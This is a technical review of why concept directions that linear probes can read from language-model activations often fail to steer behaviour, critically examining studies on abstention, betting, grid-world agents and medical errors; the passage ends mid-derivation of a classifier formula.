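# Why readable concept directions in language models often fail to control behaviour: model scale, steering method, or a general separation of representation from action

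## What the representation-action gap is and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). To do this, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. For about a decade, researchers have trained small classifiers on these activations and found that they can read many concepts from them, such as a word's part of speech, whether a statement is true, and whether a question has an answer. This suggests that researchers could find where a concept is represented in the activations and use that location to monitor the model or correct it.

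Attempts to correct a model's behaviour by steering its activations often fail. A representation-action gap exists when a classifier can reliably detect a concept in a model's activations, but the model's behaviour does not follow the concept, or pushing the activations along the concept's direction does not change the behaviour. Monitoring can still work despite this gap because it only requires detecting the concept, but steering a model to be more truthful or more cautious cannot.

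### How researchers read and change activations

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers that keeps one vector for each token of the text. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them, so a token's vector at a given layer is the sum of its initial embedding and everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries. Later layers take their input from the residual stream, so it is a natural place both to read a model's representations and to change them.

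A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on such vectors. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the vector h at one layer and one token position (often the last token of the prompt), and fits a weight vector w so that the score w·h is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Training the probe does not change the model. Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

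The mean difference, v = μ₁ − μ₀, is the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent, so it needs no fitting. Either v or the probe's weight vector w can serve as a concept direction, a vector in activation space meant to represent the concept. The two usually point in different directions because w, unlike v, depends on how widely the examples within each class are spread.

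Steering turns reading into writing. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with

h + αv

where h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position, v is the concept direction, usually scaled to length 1, and α is a number that sets how hard to push and, by its sign, which way. A large enough α will disturb almost anything the model does, so a change in output means little until one knows the side effect, the amount by which the intervention changes outputs that have nothing to do with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure it on neutral sentences, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a distance between probability distributions) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, and compare directions only at equal side effect. A failure to steer needs a check of its own,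 a positive control: an intervention already known to work, run in the same setting. Without one, a null result may reflect a broken set-up.

The logit lens, another common tool, multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token. The result shows which tokens would score highest if the computation stopped there. The lens needs no training, so it cannot overfit, but it misses concepts that correspond to no particular word or that the middle layers store in a different form from the last layer.

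In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on text A and saves an activation, then runs it on text B with the saved activation in place of B's own, and checks whether the output moves towards what A produced. Patching can copy a whole vector, including everything specific to text A, whereas steering adds the same direction to every example.

Erasure removes information about a concept. The simplest version replaces h with h − (v·h)v, where v is a direction of length 1, so that no component along v remains. A concept can often be read from other directions too, so a more thorough version trains a probe, removes the direction it found, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common answer. If the model's behaviour does not change, the behaviour probably did not depend on the linearly readable form of the concept at that point in the network.

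### Readable, controlling and used

These tools test different properties. A concept is readable if a probe can decode it. Its direction is controlling if steering along it changes behaviour as intended. The concept is used if the model's behaviour depends on it when nobody intervenes.

Researchers took some years to distinguish these, and the earliest doubts concerned readability itself. A probe is trained, so a powerful enough one will learn a rule whether or not the model encodes it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at each occurrence, and trained probes to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A small neural-network probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, so its success on the real task was weak evidence about ELMo.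 A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity, and the linear probe's higher selectivity is a good argument for using linear probes, as most current work does.

Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) did this in *Decodable but Not Actionable* for eight language models that read geometric sketches as text. One property they probed was whether a sketch as a whole had too few constraints, too many or the right number. Probes on the trained models reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.74 (an accuracy score that weights all classes equally, with 1 as perfect). Probes on the random networks reached 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the information the probes used was already in the input.

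*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read. The study erased grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and measured how well it still predicted them. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet erasing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Erasing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe read with 89.5% accuracy, lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56.5%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not detectably correlate with how much erasure harmed word prediction. When BERT instead had to fill in a word missing from its input, as it does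 in training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so a concept that is unused in one task can still have a small use in another.

Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) has become a standard reference for the point that decoding information from a model shows that it is available but doesn't establish what function it serves. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the review for this point in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They also cite work by Hase and colleagues (2023) showing that the place where researchers locate information in a model may not be a good place to edit it.

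A direction can therefore be readable without the model using it. A direction can also control behaviour without being readable. For example, adding the output vector of the word "unanswerable" to a late layer will raise the probability of that word, even if ordinary activations hardly vary along that vector and a probe restricted to it would learn nothing. Nor does control show that the model normally uses the direction, because a push can drive activations to values that no ordinary text produces, and those values may affect later layers even if the small natural variation does not. Conversely, a model may use a concept that a linear probe cannot read because it is stored in a non-linear form, or one that no single direction controls. The erasure of parts of speech in BERT removed 585 directions, and there is little reason to expect a push along one of them to have the same effect as all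 of them together.

### Two findings that share a name

Researchers use "gap" for two results that require different experiments. In the first, which I will call the behavioural gap, the model's ordinary output does not reflect information that a probe can read.

A steering gap occurs when researchers push a model's activations along a readable direction and its behaviour does not change. Only the steering gap tests control, because a behavioural gap can occur even when steering along the direction would work.

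Researchers measure a behavioural gap by comparing a probe's score with the model's own performance, and the comparison is more reliable when both are tested and scored in the same way. Liang and colleagues asked eight models to name the relation between two elements of a sketch (parallel, tangent and so on), trained probes to pick from the same labels, and scored both on the same pairs. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.68 to 0.73, and the models 0.03 to 0.34. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a looser comparison. A probe on a Qwen model separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which the paper puts 53 percentage points above output behaviour. The model caught 65 hazards and missed 79, a hit rate of 45%, so the 53 points appear to come from subtracting a hit rate from an AUROC, which is on a different scale. The gap is surely large, but the 53-point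 figure should not be compared with figures from other papers.

Okcu and colleagues measure the gap differently, using the open model gpt-oss-20b as an agent that moves through a text grid. They decode the model's position and whether it holds a key from its activations, and infer from its choices how much it values each state. They define the gap as the expected value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given the decoded state. The mean loss was 0.467 before the model wrote out its reasoning and 0.268 afterwards. The 0.467 figure warrants some caution because the values inferred before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves, while guessing at random among the four moves would predict 25%.

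In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a readable direction in a 4-billion-parameter model, but steering along it did not reliably shift the model's bets.

Abstention, where a model declines to answer, is the clearest case of one gap appearing without the other. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 12B a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. Both models often answered when they should have abstained. Lavi and colleagues then computed mean differences between unanswerable and answerable cases at many layers and positions, and kept the one that most raised the probability of abstaining. Adding it at full strength raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 96.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 19.4%. The direction does control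 abstention, which is less surprising given that they selected it for that effect. But adding it did not make the models better at telling which questions they could answer, since at full strength they also abstained on 95.2% of the answerable ones.

Sadeghi and Becker found something similar in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for the related concept of whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer.

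### Unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

A study posted to an online forum in 2026 shows a behavioural gap clearly. It used SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions, of which 2,338 have answers and 1,031 do not, for example because they are subjective, hypothetical or about the future. The experimenters ran each question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, saved the residual-stream vector at the last prompt token for all 32 layers, and trained a probe on each layer to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Balanced accuracy reached 97.4% by about layer 15. This measure averages the success rates on the two classes, so guessing scores 50% even when one class is much larger. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct then classified each of Llama's responses as an answer or an abstention. Llama abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

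The study's counts allow a fairer comparison than 97.4 against 24.4. Llama also abstained on 641 answerable questions, or 27.4% of them, slightly more than the 24.4% of unanswerable ones. As a classifier of answerability, its abstentions have a balanced accuracy of about 48.5%, no better than chance. Part of this may be good behaviour, since a model may decline an answerable question because it lacks the fact. In that case, abstention depends more on whether the model can answer than on whether an answer exists, and the probe measured only the latter.

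The experimenters also tested whether the unanswerable questions Llama answered were the ones its activations marked least strongly as unanswerable. They computed the mean difference in activations between answerable and unanswerable questions at layer 15, then projected each question's activations onto it. Positive values were on the answerable side.

| Question and response | Questions | Mean projection |
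|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered | 1,696 | +1.43 |
| Answerable, abstained | 641 | +1.56 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 780 | −1.82 |

The unanswerable questions that Llama answered lay further toward the unanswerable side than those it abstained on (−1.82 versus −1.47), so a weak internal signal is a poor explanation for the wrong answers. The difference is small, about a third of a standard deviation, and the two groups overlap heavily. It may also come from the questions themselves. Some SelfAware questions are philosophical, and a thoughtful paragraph is a reasonable reply to them, but a judge with only two labels could well count it as an answer.

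The judge is a weakness in any case, because the experimenters checked only 15 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with all 15, but that is compatible with an error rate of nearly one in five. They also tested only one model, at one size. They did not intervene on the activations, so their results do not show whether the direction controls abstention or whether anything in Llama uses it.

The most serious doubt is that the probe may have been detecting the style of the questions rather than whether they could be answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) reports that a classifier trained only on the words of SelfAware questions, without a language model, predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.87. The answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in vocabulary and genre, so a probe can score very well by picking up style. Wagner also tested CREPE,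 a collection of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, a classifier using only the words scored 0.59, and a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.73, compared with 0.99 for the same kind of probe on SelfAware. A probe trained on SelfAware still scored 0.67 on CREPE, so it does detect something beyond surface style, but the signal is moderate. If much of the 97.4% reflects style, Llama's failure to act on it is less puzzling, because nobody would expect a model to abstain from a question on account of its genre.

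Wagner's work also shows that the size of a behavioural gap depends on how the model is asked. When prompted to say whether it could correctly answer each SelfAware question, Llama 3.1 8B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81. Its ordinary confidence in its answers gave 0.67, even with a classifier trained on top. The information could therefore reach the model's output, but it was only weakly reflected in how confidently the model answered.

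### Three explanations

The gaps have at least three possible explanations, which do not all apply to the same cases. Bad steering, for instance, cannot explain why Llama answered unanswerable questions without being steered.

The model-scale explanation is that the models in these experiments were too small to connect the concepts they represent to what they do. If so, the gap should narrow when the same test is repeated on larger models of the same family.

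If the steering method is at fault, the concept does influence behaviour, but the experimenters steered along the wrong direction, in the wrong place or at the wrong strength, or scored the result badly. A better intervention should then succeed on the same model and concept where the earlier one failed.

One possible explanation is a general separation of representation from action, in which language models of any size contain information that their actions do not depend on. If this is right, the gap should persist in larger models and under interventions that pass a positive control, and erasing the concept should leave ordinary behaviour mostly unchanged.

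## Experiments in which a readable concept did not control behaviour

Most of the evidence for steering failures comes from small open models and a few tasks. Four papers from 2026 give the fullest accounts. One covers bets, one covers moves in a grid world and two cover medical errors, all in models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. In each case, a trained readout recovered relevant information from the activations, but intervening on those activations changed behaviour little or failed to improve it. The papers differ in how well the intervention matched the concept the researchers had read, which affects what each failure implies for the three explanations.

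### Bets after paper and realised losses

An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss, which becomes a realised loss when she sells them. In 2016 the economist Alex Imas reported that people take more risk after a paper loss but less after a realised one, which economists call the realisation effect. Walsh and Barkett tested whether language models show this effect, and whether a model represents the difference between paper and realised outcomes.

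The researchers first described gains and losses to 25 models and asked for a next bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a slot-machine risk level from 1 to 5. The answers depended on how the prompt described the outcome, but not in the way people's choices do. The models bet more after larger realised losses, whereas people bet less.

The internal tests used Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Walsh and Barkett wrote matched pairs of prompts, one with a paper outcome and one with a realised outcome, in settings such as finance, budgets and casinos. They computed a direction as the mean difference in layer 18 activations between the two versions, over 756 pairs. They then projected the activations of held-out pairs onto this direction and counted how often the realised version scored higher, where guessing would give 50%. It scored higher in 91.1% of 756 validation pairs. On the 324 pairs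 that asked for a bet or an investment choice, the figure was 80.6%, so the concept was readable there too, though less clearly.

For the steering test, they scaled the direction to length 1, multiplied it by a number between −50 and +150, and added it to the last token at layer 18 while Gemma answered the 648 prompts in those 324 pairs. A positive number steers towards "realised". The table shows the change from Gemma's unsteered answers.

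| Push | Mean change in bet (francs) | Mean change in risk level | Median change in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 |

Bets rose slightly whichever way the model was steered, and the median change in its answers was zero. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the direction does not reliably control risk-taking. A zero median is weaker evidence than it looks, because the median stays at zero unless at least half of the answers move the same way, and small changes may not show on a whole-number scale from 1 to 5.

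The conclusion of "no reversal" also fits the risk levels less well than the bets. The risk levels fall steadily as steering goes from −50 to +150, changing sign on the way, and less risk after a push towards "realised" would match the human effect. The total change is only 0.17 of a point, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so it could easily be noise.

### Whether the push was too weak

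Walsh and Barkett reject the explanation that their steering was too weak. They argue that if it were, positive and negative steering should still have moved behaviour in opposite directions.

This argument doesn't work because a push too weak to affect the bets would also leave them roughly unchanged in both directions, which is close to what the table shows. A missing reversal would be informative if positive pushes had clearly moved the bets and negative pushes had moved them the same way, since that would suggest a general disturbance rather than control by the concept, but neither kind of push had a clear effect. The only negative push was also a third the size of the largest positive one.

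The readout results allow a rough check on whether the steering was strong enough. On the betting prompts, the realised version of a pair projected on average 137 units higher than the paper version. If Walsh and Barkett measured this along the direction scaled to length 1, the push of −50 equals about a third of that gap, and the push of +150 slightly exceeds it. The negative test would then be weak, and the strongest positive test would be reasonable in strength.

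If the projections instead used the unscaled mean difference, the pushes were far too strong. The average gap of 417 on the training pairs would then equal the squared length of the mean difference, making its length about 20. The natural difference on the betting prompts would be only about 7 units of steering, so even a push of 50 would be about seven times as large. The paper does not specify which version of the direction the projections used, so the pushes could have been anywhere from modest to far outside the normal range.

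Walsh and Barkett ran a positive control, which should show whether the push affected Gemma's computation at all. They asked Gemma to label the same prompts as "realised" or "paper" and compared the probabilities of the two labels. "Realised" was the more probable label for 12.0% of the prompts under a push of −100, 14.0% without a push and 19.8% under +100. The shift was in the expected direction, and the increase from 0 to +100 was about 38 of the 648 prompts, so the push probably did affect the computation.

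It is still a poor positive control. Gemma's unsteered accuracy on this task was 52%, barely above chance, so nobody knew beforehand that steering could work on it. The control used a different direction, built from all the pairs rather than only the training pairs, and some prompts mistakenly contained the labelling instruction twice. Walsh and Barkett treat the control only as a diagnostic.

It is also unclear whether steering should have changed the bets. If rewriting a prompt from "paper" to "realised" hardly changes what Gemma bets, then steering that perfectly imitated the rewrite would hardly change it either. The prompt-only results pool 25 models, so we cannot tell from them what Gemma does. Walsh and Barkett compared Gemma's bets within pairs and found that pairs with a larger difference in projection did not have a larger difference in bets (a correlation of 0.072). This is consistent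 with a model that represents realisation status but does not use it for betting. If Gemma is such a model, the steering result matches its ordinary behaviour and is not a failure of steering.

Walsh and Barkett favour a similar explanation, in which the direction tracks the prompt's meaning while the numbers come from learned defaults or from figures in the text. They limit the finding to one model, layer and steering method, and recommend repeating the experiment across layers 14 to 22 and at all token positions.

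### Moves in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues studied an agent on a task more like planning. In a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, gpt-oss-20b must collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. The whole grid is visible, and a planner can compute the best move from every state, so the researchers know exactly when the agent errs.

In symbols, the value lost by the agent's choice of move, which the paper calls the belief-action gap, is

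R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here a is the move the agent made, a′ ranges over the four possible moves, and T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from state s. g is how much the agent appears to value a state. E is an average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probabilities that probes on its activations assign to them. In an invented example from the paper, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. If it moves up, the gap is zero, even if the probes are wrong about its position.

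The gap narrowed from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model reasoned, although the probes became less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on the agent's exact cell and from 100% to 89.5% on whether the agent held the key. So the improvement didn't come from a more readable representation of the grid.

Some of the fall in R may come from the method. Okcu and colleagues estimated g from the agent's own moves, separately before and after reasoning, and the estimate from after reasoning predicted unseen moves better (45.2% against 29.2%). Moves usually score closer to the best available under an estimate that predicts them better, which lowers R even if the agent uses its information no better than before.

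A separate experiment in a four-room grid compared what the activations contain with what the agent does. The researchers trained the same kind of value model on the same activations twice, once to predict the agent's actual moves and once to predict the planner's. It predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves and 96.0% of the planner's, so the activations contained most of the information needed to choose well. The comparison somewhat favours the planner, because shortest-path moves follow a regular rule and the agent's moves include random choices.

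#### Editing activations and editing text

To test control, Okcu and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning, edited the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens, and forced it to choose a move. A non-linear readout at these token positions predicted how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one move over the others. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, against 0.644 for a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning.

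Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, and a random direction of the same size did so equally often. A second intervention copied activations into the current run from a different decision, in which the model preferred another move. Copying a low-dimensional part of these activations never produced the intended move. Copying the complete state of all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer tested.

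Adding text to the model's reasoning had a much larger effect. The researchers inserted a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed the model's second choice to be correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, the sentence switched the forced choice every time. When that probability was 95% or more, the sentence still switched 62.5% of choices. A neutral sentence of similar form switched only 9.6%.

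The readout at this site detected how decided the model was, while the steering targeted which move it chose. The contrast between 3.6% and 62.5% or more therefore does not show that the model does not use a readable concept. A matching test would push the model towards being more or less decided and measure whether its probabilities sharpened or flattened. This experiment shows only that one direction for a particular move had no more effect than chance at a site where the researchers could read how decided the model was.

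Copying all the activations at those 12 tokens in one layer redirected only a fifth of the choices, which helps to explain why editing a single direction there did so little. The median reasoning trace was 1,480 tokens long, and the model could still use the prompt and all the earlier reasoning, which the edit did not change. An added sentence, by contrast, changes the activations at every layer for each of its tokens, and it names the desired move just before the model answers. The model's choice clearly depends on activations somewhere, since text can affect it only through them.

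Okcu and colleagues say they could not run a positive control because they knew of no steering direction that works on this model. They also say their result does not rule out that the model uses the information.

### Medical errors

#### Hazards that a triage model missed

*Interpretability without actionability* tested whether interventions could make a model catch medical hazards it had missed. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 patient messages for the study, and the other 200 came from real encounters with patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged 144 messages hazardous, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct missed 79 of these.

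The experimenters steered Qwen in two ways. First, they subtracted the mean activation for missed hazards from the mean for caught ones, and added the resulting direction to the last token's activation at layer 22 or 23. (The paper calls the layer-22 version activation patching, but it adds a scaled direction instead of copying activations from another run.) Second, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many learned features, only some of which are active at once. They fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average values in caught cases.

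They also tested Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can set by hand. The counts for Steerling below cover only the physician-written messages.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer-23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
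| Qwen, layer-22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer-23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features, layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The paper concludes that current methods correct at most a minority of errors, and suggests that the gap may be a fundamental property of language models. However, the three kinds of result should be considered separately.

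Steering at layer 23 partly worked. Its net gain grew from 0 cases at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, while a random direction at strength 5 produced a net loss of six. The gain was still growing at strength 10, the highest tested, so stronger steering might have corrected more cases. However, the experimenters built the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. They also don't report how many new false alarms occurred among the 256 benign messages, and steering that made Qwen call everything urgent would count as a success by their measure.

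The autoencoder result looks more like a fault in the set-up. Neither the hazard features, even at double strength, nor random features changed any output. The method replaces the layer's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never exact, so the replacement alone should have changed some responses. It is at least as likely that the edit never reached the model as that later layers compensated for it, which is the paper's explanation. A positive control would have distinguished the two, but the experimenters ran none.

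Steerling's results may be mostly chance. Setting hazard concepts to zero should make the model less likely to report a hazard, yet it did best of the five fixed levels tested. Setting them to the high end of the values they had when the model caught a hazard did about as well, correcting 19 missed hazards but losing 24 that had been caught. Setting random concepts to zero corrected more than either. Almost all the concept values were already close to zero, so setting them to zero changed little. Steerling's baseline answers involved random sampling, and it caught 36% of the physician-written hazards. If each hazard had the same 36% chance of being caught in a new run without steering, about 30 of the 85 missed hazards would become catches and about 30 of the 47 catches would become misses, which is close to what the random concepts produced. A second unsteered run would show how many of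 the changes came from sampling.

The study's probes may also have detected something other than hazard. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real, so a classifier that recognised only a message's source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe on Qwen scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much computation. That is close to its best score of 0.98, so it may have relied largely on vocabulary.

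The scoring was unreliable too. The experimenters counted a hazard as caught if Qwen's response contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". But Qwen often addressed the care coordinator and recommended contacting the patient's provider, which the list did not include. With a better list, the share of hazards counted as caught rose from 45% to 73%, and the number counted as missed fell from 79 to 39. So about half of the errors that steering was supposed to correct were not errors, and the direction from "missed" to "caught" may partly have captured a difference in phrasing.

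The steering direction also differed from the hazard direction that the probe had found. The hazard direction separated hazardous from benign messages, whereas the steering direction separated caught from missed hazards. The cosine between the two directions was 0.50, where 1 would mean that they were identical. The experimenters never steered Qwen along the hazard direction, so the study does not test whether that direction controls behaviour.

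#### Wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) ran a much larger set of interventions on a different kind of medical error. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered each of 10,178 exam questions ten times, reasoning step by step. When at least six of the ten answers were correct, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking" if they exceeded 200 tokens, as more than 99% of wrong answers did. These errors seem a good target for correction because the model usually answers the same questions correctly. On 1,273 test questions, taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, to 72.7%.

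The concept is only weakly readable, though. A probe on the last token of a finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with an AUROC of 0.672 and a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Liu's abstract gives the balanced accuracy as 71.6%, but that is the plain accuracy, and always guessing the more common class would score 66.7%. Just before the model began its answer, balanced accuracy was 54.4%. Most of the signal therefore develops while the model writes, so a steering method has little signal to use at the start. A separate probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers better, with 81.5% accuracy.

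Liu tried 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength on the test questions. They included mean differences, probe weights, pushes at up to five layers at once, and directions taken from the end of the question. None reliably improved accuracy. The best gained 1.8 points, well within chance, and a few significantly reduced accuracy. One of the main versions detected which kind of error the activations resembled and pushed along the matching direction. It changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4, so a small benefit remains possible. Nine combinations on Qwen 2.5 7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

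In the three conditions where Liu compared the answers themselves, steering changed 38% to 56% of them, so weak steering cannot explain these results as it might explain Gemma's bets. Steering introduced about as many errors as it corrected, or more.

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with whatever the model needs in order to answer correctly. To measure the overlap, Liu computed a direction for each of three kinds of error (overthinking, wrong facts and broken logic) by subtracting its mean activation from that of correct answers. The specificity ratio is the share of a direction's squared length that lies outside the average of the three:

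specificity = ‖v − p‖² / ‖v‖²

where v is the direction for one kind of error and p is the part of v that points along the average. For overthinking the ratio was 0.119, so 88% of the direction was common to all three kinds of error. Pushing every answer along the shared direction, supposedly towards correctness, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

Liu contrasts this with the direction for refusing a request, which steers successfully and has a specificity of 0.999, and suggests checking specificity before steering. The comparison only weakly supports that suggestion, because the average comes from three kinds of medical error, and any direction unrelated to them will score close to 1. A random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.9998 on average, with no reason to expect it to steer anything. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's specificity fell to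 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335. High specificity therefore does not predict control, though low specificity may well be a sign of side effects.

The erasure test is more informative. Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, a net loss of 46 questions. In a comparison on 300 questions, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing ten random directions one at a time raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and lowered it by 2.0 at worst. So the model seems to use something along this direction when it answers. Liu notes that the data fit two explanations, that the direction might share space with the computation that produces correct answers or that it might be part of that computation. Either way, this direction is a poor example of information that a model holds but does not use.

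Liu also reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence on a question and how much steering helped, but does not explain how it was calculated. A correlation near zero is unsurprising with a probe this weak and an average effect near zero.

Liu's is the only one of the four papers with a positive control that clearly worked. Using the same code, Liu steered Llama towards refusing 50 borderline requests, and refusals rose from 4 to 9 at the best setting. Steering in the opposite direction did not raise them. This rules out broken code, but refusal is determined at the start of a response, and Liu steered it at layers 26 to 28 with larger multipliers than in most of the medical tests. The control does not show that any fixed steering vector could repair a long chain of reasoning. Liu knows of no task requiring such reasoning on which steering has an established record.

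Liu did improve accuracy with one intervention, a small neural network trained on the same labels to adjust the activation at layer 16. The network's correction depended on the current activation instead of being the same for every question. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, with 140 wrong answers corrected and 104 correct answers made wrong (p = 0.025). The gain is modest, and unsteered accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run, so the experiment needs repeating. If the gain is replicated, part of the failure comes from using one fixed direction.

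Liu also cites a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues on agents that call external software tools, in which a probe reached 99% while the model still failed to act. This result is a behavioural gap, but it should not count as another failure of steering, because the paper's title presents a method for changing such agents through their representations.

### Which explanations remain open

The four studies cannot rule out model scale as the explanation, because none of them repeated its test on a larger model of the same family. The largest model, gpt-oss-20b, has 20 billion parameters, but its task and interventions differed too much from the others for a comparison to show the effect of size. Liu expects larger models to make fewer overthinking errors, but that would not show that steering corrects those errors better in larger models.

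Poor steering could also explain the failures in all these experiments. The researchers in the betting study tried only one layer, and the steering strength they used is uncertain. Okcu and colleagues read decisiveness but steered towards a move, and the triage experimenters did not steer along the hazard direction. Poor steering is least likely to explain Liu's results, because those tests varied the direction, layer and strength and included a working control. Even so, a learned correction did better than the fixed ones.

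Showing a general separation of representation from action would require evidence that ordinary behaviour does not depend on the readable information. Only Liu erased the direction being studied, and accuracy fell, which suggests that behaviour did depend on it. The best evidence for a separation is the within-pair comparison of Gemma's bets, but it is only a correlation. In the table, "separation" means a general separation of representation from action, and "method" means bad steering.

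| Study | Model and size | Concept | Layer | Intervention | Positive control | Result | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and Barkett | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Paper or realised outcome | 18 | Mean difference, −50 to +150 | Weak: "realised" label rose from 14.0% to 19.8% | Median change in bets and risk of 0 | Scale, method, separation |
| Okcu and colleagues | gpt-oss, 20 billion | Decisiveness read; choice of move steered | Several, last 12 reasoning tokens | Direction for a move; copying the full state | No known steering direction; added text worked | 3.6% intended moves, same as random; 20.8% with full state | Scale, method, separation |
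| *Interpretability without actionability* | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Medical hazard read; caught minus missed steered | 14, 22, 23 | Added direction; autoencoder features | None | At best 19 of 79 corrected, 4 of 65 lost | Scale, method, separation |
| *Interpretability without actionability* | Steerling, 8 billion | Medical hazard | Concept layer | Setting named concepts | None | No better than random concepts | Scale, method, separation |
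| Liu | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Overthinking errors | Mainly 11 to 19 | 29 fixed linear pushes; erasure | Refusals rose from 4 to 9 of 50 | No reliable gain; erasure cost 3.6 points | Scale, and method for learned corrections; separation less likely |

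## Steering method: whether the wrong direction was used

The direction that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it need not be the one that changes behaviour most. Researchers who have trained a probe may naturally steer along its vector because they already have it. If steering fails, the reason may be only that they chose a poor vector, and another vector for the same concept might have worked.

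*RAPTOR* (2026), a paper about training linear probes, steers by adding the probe's own weight vector w to the activations. It counts steering as successful when the probe's probability reaches an extreme value, which happened almost every time. This is close to guaranteed, because adding αw to an activation h raises the probe's score w·h by α times the squared length of w, whatever the rest of the model does. The researchers acknowledge that a change in the probe's output is weak evidence about the generated text, and they had a language model judge the text separately.

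### Why the best classifier can be a poor steering direction

Suppose that activations with the concept follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁, and activations without it follow one with mean μ₀. Suppose also that both have the same covariance Σ, a matrix that records how widely the activations spread within a class. The best possible classifier compares how probable an activation h is under each distribution:

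log p₁(h)/p₀(h) = ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) − ½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h + constant

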